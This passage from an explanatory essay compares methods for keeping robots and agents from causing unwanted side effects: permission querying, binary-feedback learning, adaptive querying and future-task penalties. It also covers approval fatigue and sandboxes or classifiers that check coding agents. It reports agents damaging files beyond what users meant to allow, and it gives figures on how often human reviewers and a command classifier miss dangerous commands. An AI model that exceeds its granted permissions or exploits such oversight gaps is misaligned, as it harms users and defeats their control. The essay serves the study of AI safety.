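Suppose the long way around runs past a room where a baby is asleep, and the robot's wheels are loud. The robot's feature list doesn't include whether the baby is awake. The long way changes no unknown feature, so the linear program returns it as the safely-optimal policy before the robot has asked anything. More questions cannot reveal the problem, because the robot can ask only about features on its list. If the person then refuses permission for the carpet and the door, the robot goes past the baby as a result.

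Saisubramanian and colleagues trace such harms to the limited scope of the agent's model. In their example, a self-driving car splashes pedestrians because its model leaves out that people dislike being splashed. They distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as unwelcome, since a robot may detect a scratch it has left on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. Querying handles that case because the scratch is an unknown feature, one the robot does not know whether it may change, so it leaves the wall alone until it has asked. Querying fails when the robot's description of the world does not include scratches.

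Designers cannot guarantee a complete feature list just by trying to write one. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that side effects are hard to identify in advance, that designers often test a system in one setting and sell it in another, and that preferences differ between people and cultures. For example, robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale for some time before one caught the hair of a woman sleeping on her floor in South Korea, a problem that emerged only after the machines reached Asia.

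Adding more features helps. Irrelevant ones take computing time but none of the person's attention, because the robot never asks about them. Someone still has to think of each feature, though. A designer could try a catch-all feature, such as whether a room differs in any way from a photograph taken at the start. Under the conservative rule, that feature would stop the robot from changing almost anything in the room, and a yes to it would permit almost any change. Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe having the person rearrange the surroundings, which works even if the agent knows nothing about its side effects.

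### What one mistaken yes does

Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume that the person understands the robot's features. Suppose the person would mind all the changes in the switch example, and the robot asks about the carpet and door d2. The person thinks "the carpet" means the doormat and says the robot may change it. The robot lists the carpet as free and removes the constraint against dirtying it. The four-step route is now the best permitted one, so the robot will dirty the carpet.

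A mistaken no is much less serious. At worst, the robot takes eleven extra steps to avoid a carpet it could have crossed.

If this person wrongly says yes 5 per cent of the time, independently for each feature, the robot does forbidden damage with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, because a yes to either feature opens a better route. If the robot had asked nothing, the probability would be zero. The earlier argument that a question can never leave the robot worse off therefore depends on correct answers.

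The robot asks only about relevant features, which are the ones it will change if the person lets it, so a mistaken yes is more likely to do harm. A mistaken yes about box b3 would be harmless because no good plan moves b3, but the robot would not ask about b3.

The 2020 robot has the information it would need to catch some of these mistakes. It starts with a probability that each feature is free, but after a yes it treats the feature as certainly free. Take the designer who gave the carpet a 0.02 chance of being free. If the person says yes whenever the carpet is free, and also 5 per cent of the time when it is locked, then after a yes the chance that it is free is

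0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

The carpet is still more likely to be locked than free, so the robot should ask again. A second yes raises the probability that it is free to about 0.89, if mistakes in the two answers are independent. Mistakes from inattention might be, but a person who thinks the question is about the doormat will make the same mistake twice. Only a better question would help then, perhaps one with a picture. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that choosing representations people can interpret is largely an open problem.

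The method also assumes that only one person decides what the robot may change. If one resident allows changes to the carpet and another forbids them, the model has no rule for which answer counts. Zhang and colleagues leave robots with several users to future work.

### How carefully people answer

The best recent measurements of how often people approve an agent's requests come from coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of the prompts, according to Anthropic's 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software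 practitioners, cites a figure of 93 per cent.

Anthropic says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate is not an error rate. A post on the Hyrax blog reports a more telling test, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked roughly 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. If the robot's owner were equally inattentive, a question about two locked features would produce at least one wrong yes 98 per cent of the time.

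Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, in which a classifier does much of the reviewing, so it had a reason to make manual review look bad. A carpet is also easier to understand than a line of code. But in the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, only 47.7 per cent of respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully. More said that they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6 per cent) or when a request is unexpected (63.6 per cent).

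Some people stop answering altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

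These findings partly support the Michigan approach, because it asks few questions and asks about effects. Even with 14 unknown carpets, the 2020 robot asks at most 14 questions, well short of the 50 prompts after which the testers missed nearly everything. A person asked "May I dirty the carpet?" can tell what will happen, which is often unclear from a command.

Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, although they approve nearly all its individual prompts. People may read a plan more carefully than the twentieth small request. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, so the gap does not measure attention alone. It still suggests that one considered question, as in the 2018 paper, may get a better answer than a long series of questions.

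### Answers with conditions attached

A person asked whether the robot may move box b1 may well reply, "Yes, if it's empty." The robot cannot represent this answer, since every feature must be free or locked. If it records a yes, it could break the glasses inside. Recording a no is safe, but if the door is free and the carpet is not, the robot walks nine steps when six might have been enough.

The designer can extend the model instead. Suppose the robot can lift the lid and look inside, which takes one step and bothers nobody. The planner then bars every state in which b1 has moved and the robot has not seen that it is empty. The route takes seven steps if the box is empty and ten if it is full, in which case looking has wasted a step. Looking saves steps on average if the chance that the box is empty is above one in three. To handle this one natural reply, the designer needs a new feature,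 a new action and an estimate of that chance.

Conditional permissions are probably common. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that participants could accept a permission in one place and refuse the same one in another, depending on its scope, the task and the environment. Some relied on a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer in which the agent may act more freely, and required further approval outside it, which is a condition that software can check.

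Separate answers about each feature can also mislead the robot when the person would object only to a combination of changes. A person may let the robot open d2 while imagining the outside door d3 shut, and later let it open d3 while imagining d2 shut. Both answers are honest, but if the robot opens both doors, the cat gets out. The planner can handle a rule against opening both, but the robot never asks whether the person has one.

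The robot could instead ask about a whole route, such as "May I push this box aside and open that door?" The person then judges the combination of changes that the robot would produce. The switch example has four such questions, one for each route that changes anything, which is also the number of relevant features. However, a refusal is less informative. If the person says no to the route through b1 and d2, the robot does not know whether the box or the door is the problem, so it cannot tell whether the route that needs only d2 is still worth proposing.

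People can also state rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing three ways to supervise an assistant through 18 actions in one simulated day, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport. One group allowed or denied each action. For the second group, the assistant did whatever it judged to fit the request and asked when it was unsure. The third group first set standing rules that made the assistant act, refuse or ask. These three outcomes match the free, locked and unknown sets, although the participants' rules applied to actions and the Michigan robot's apply to features.

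Answers may also be linked, as when a person treats all boxes alike. Ignoring the link makes the robot ask some extra questions but does not make it less safe.

### Things that change without the robot

Zhang and colleagues assume that only the robot changes features, which they say future work could relax. A test world in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) breaks this assumption, because a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person, who eats it if it reaches the end.

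Suppose the Michigan robot had a task in this restaurant, and one unknown feature recorded whether someone has eaten the sushi. The linear program would bar every state in which that feature has changed, so it would permit only plans in which the robot takes the dish away from the diner. If the dish's position were also an unknown feature, the belt would change it at the first step, and the program would have no solution.

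One repair is to compare each feature with the value it would have had at that moment if the robot had done nothing, instead of its value at the start. The sushi would have been eaten anyway, so the robot may leave it alone. If someone else opens d2 during the run, the door is then compared with its open state, and the robot may walk through it.

Resetting the comparison at every step to the world as it now is can lead an agent to ignore the delayed effects of its actions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens its front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so an agent that compares only with the latest default has no reason to go back and shut the door. A comparison that runs from the start of the task still counts the broken vase as the agent's doing, but it requires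 predicting what other people and the wind will do, and Krakovna and colleagues note that it is not always obvious what "doing nothing" means.

The robot's model of its own actions can also be wrong, and the linear program guarantees safety only within the model. Suppose the robot can always step around a carpet in the model, but in fact it slips one time in twenty. In the corridor with ten forbidden carpets, it plans to step around each one, and the model predicts no damage. The chance that it dirties at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

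### From the plan to the action

The Michigan robot follows the policy its linear program computed, because its controller looks up each action in that policy. With an agent built on a language model, a developer or user typically states the limits in words, and a trained network then produces the next action. This arrangement has no equivalent of a barred state, so even perfect answers do not ensure that the agent keeps to them.

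An agent can also do something the person did not mean to allow without ignoring an instruction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites a user report about a prompt to run the command `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In the terms of the switch example, the person has agreed to a route without knowing which features it changes, and the agent may not have worked that out either.

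The usual reply is to enforce the limits outside the model, as the shields described earlier do for learning agents. A sandbox makes some actions impossible, much as the planner can delete unsafe actions. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A classifier that inspects each command takes less upkeep but offers weaker assurance. In the test that Hyrax reports, it let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, though it blocked far more than the human testers did. The Michigan method could supply the settings for a sandbox, since an answer about a feature is a rule that software can apply, but only where someone can say which commands change which features.

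### Learning what is safe from labels

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) drops two of the Michigan method's assumptions. The agent does not know how its actions affect the world, and it has no list of features to ask about. Between runs, a person labels state-action pairs as safe or unsafe, and the agent can ask only about states it has already seen. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that must not roll off the stairs or vacuum up its owner's possessions.

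The designer supplies a class of candidate safety rules, one of which must be correct, and one policy that is known to be safe, such as standing still. The algorithm, called SABRE, then works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate rule that agrees with all the labels so far.
2. Allow only the known safe policy and policies that every remaining rule calls safe.
3. Among the allowed policies, learn one that tends to reach states where the remaining rules disagree. Run it for a number of episodes, and ask the person to label the disputed actions.
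4. Repeat. At the end, find the best allowed policy for the actual task.

Suppose the person objects to the robot moving boxes above a weight limit that the robot does not know. If the person has labelled a 2-kilogram box safe and a 10-kilogram box unsafe, the limit lies between those weights, and the robot may move only boxes up to 2 kilograms. A label for a 6-kilogram box halves the uncertain range. If the robot comes across boxes of suitable weights, four labels narrow the range from 8 kilograms to half a kilogram.

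The number of labels grows slowly as the designer demands more precision. In Bennett and colleagues' bounds, cutting the allowed shortfall in reward from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of runs by at least ten but only about doubles the number of labels, ignoring smaller factors. The agent is guaranteed with certainty never to take an unsafe action while learning.

That certainty depends on the class of rules. If the person cares about fragility, the robot will infer from the 2-kilogram label that a 1-kilogram box of glasses is safe to move, which is another form of the missing-feature problem. A mistaken answer also affects more boxes than it does in the Michigan method. If the true limit is 5 kilograms and the person wrongly labels a 9-kilogram box safe, the robot will rule out the correct rule and move every box up to 9 kilograms. With the Michigan method, one wrong yes would lead the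 robot to move only one wrong box.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial problem with four actions, five steps per run and 21 hidden states. The agent could learn the safety rule quickly on a path with low reward or slowly on one with higher reward. As they expected, its returns were negative at first, while it explored. They repeated the 7,000-run test five times and describe it as a proof of concept.

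### Choosing where and how to ask

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a more recent method that also chooses the form of the question. The person might approve or reject an action, say how bad it is, correct the robot while it works, pick the safer of two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. These formats differ in effort and detail. The robot knows how much effort each one takes and how likely the person is to respond to it, and it has a fixed budget.

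In each round, the robot does the following:

- It sorts the states into groups by their features, such as whether a vase is present and whether the floor is carpeted.
- It picks more states from the groups where the latest feedback differed most from its own predictions.
- It chooses a format for the questions, weighing what it has learned from each format against the effort, the chance of a response and how seldom it has used the format.
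- It trains a classifier on the answers, which predicts whether each action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. These carry penalties of 0, 5 and 10.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested this in four simulated worlds and report that it kept side-effect penalties at or below those of the alternatives. Corrections worked well on their own with little feedback, but they require constant supervision. Plain approval, the format closest to the Michigan robot's questions, needed more answers but improved considerably when combined with corrections.

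The robot's caution raised its average cost to reach the goal. In a city-navigation task, that cost was about 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew the true penalties. In the vase world, it was 63, compared with 36 for the robot that ignored side effects and 54 for the one that knew the penalties. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the effect on the task as not substantial, which is hard to reconcile with the 75 per cent increase over the robot that ignored side effects in the vase world.

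Before any answers arrive, Anand and Saisubramanian's approach marks every action as safe, whereas the Michigan robot treats every unknown feature as locked. Their approach also ends with a penalty rather than a prohibition, so the robot may still accept damage in exchange for a shorter route. The method picks states without checking whether a good plan would pass through them, so it could use up questions on something like box b3. They group the 2020 Michigan paper with methods that ask at random or along the shortest path, which does not fit its set-cover heuristics.

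The method still assumes that any feedback the person gives is accurate and that the designer picks the few features from which the classifier learns. In the vase world these are the vase and the carpet, so the classifier could not learn that the person minds noise. The feedback was simulated in three of the worlds and came from recorded human play and eye movements in the fourth. Anand and Saisubramanian plan studies with users.

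### Asking compared with penalising

Krakovna and colleagues discuss minimax-regret querying in their review of related work, alongside a method that infers people's preferences from how they have arranged their surroundings. They call both methods promising but object that each needs a set of state features, which adds to the designer's burden. Their own method is a penalty that requires neither a feature list nor answers to queries.

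The method rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible. It calculates the reward as if the agent, after its current task, will have to reach some other state, with every state equally likely to be the goal. If the agent has broken the vase, it can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, and it loses reward. To keep the agent from interfering with the sushi, the method gives credit only for goals that would also have been reachable if the agent had done nothing.

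They compared this with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. In one world the agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner, from which nobody can recover it. Both moves make the starting state unreachable, so the simpler reward was the same for both and the agent took the shorter route, pushing the box into the corner. The future-task agent pushed it to the side. An exact version of the method avoided all side effects and interference in the worlds where they could run it, but it ran out of memory in the largest. An approximate version that could run there still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no such reward.

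The future-task agent protects whatever keeps options open, whether or not anyone cares about it, and unlike the querying agent, it cannot ask the person what it may change. But because it uses a penalty instead of the person's answers, a mistaken yes cannot mislead it, and it works when the person is away.

The objection about features holds only in part. Krakovna and colleagues' agent does not need features that a person can understand, which is an advantage. But its future tasks are still defined by states, so if the state does not record whether the baby is awake, the agent loses no future task by waking it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that such penalties generally assume the agent's description of the world is good enough to measure the change.

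Krakovna and colleagues suggest combining their reward with human oversight, so that the agent needs less input from people. A robot using the Michigan method could still rule out any route that changes a locked or unknown feature, then use a future-task reward to choose among the remaining routes. That would protect things that are included in its state but that nobody thought to put on the list of questions.
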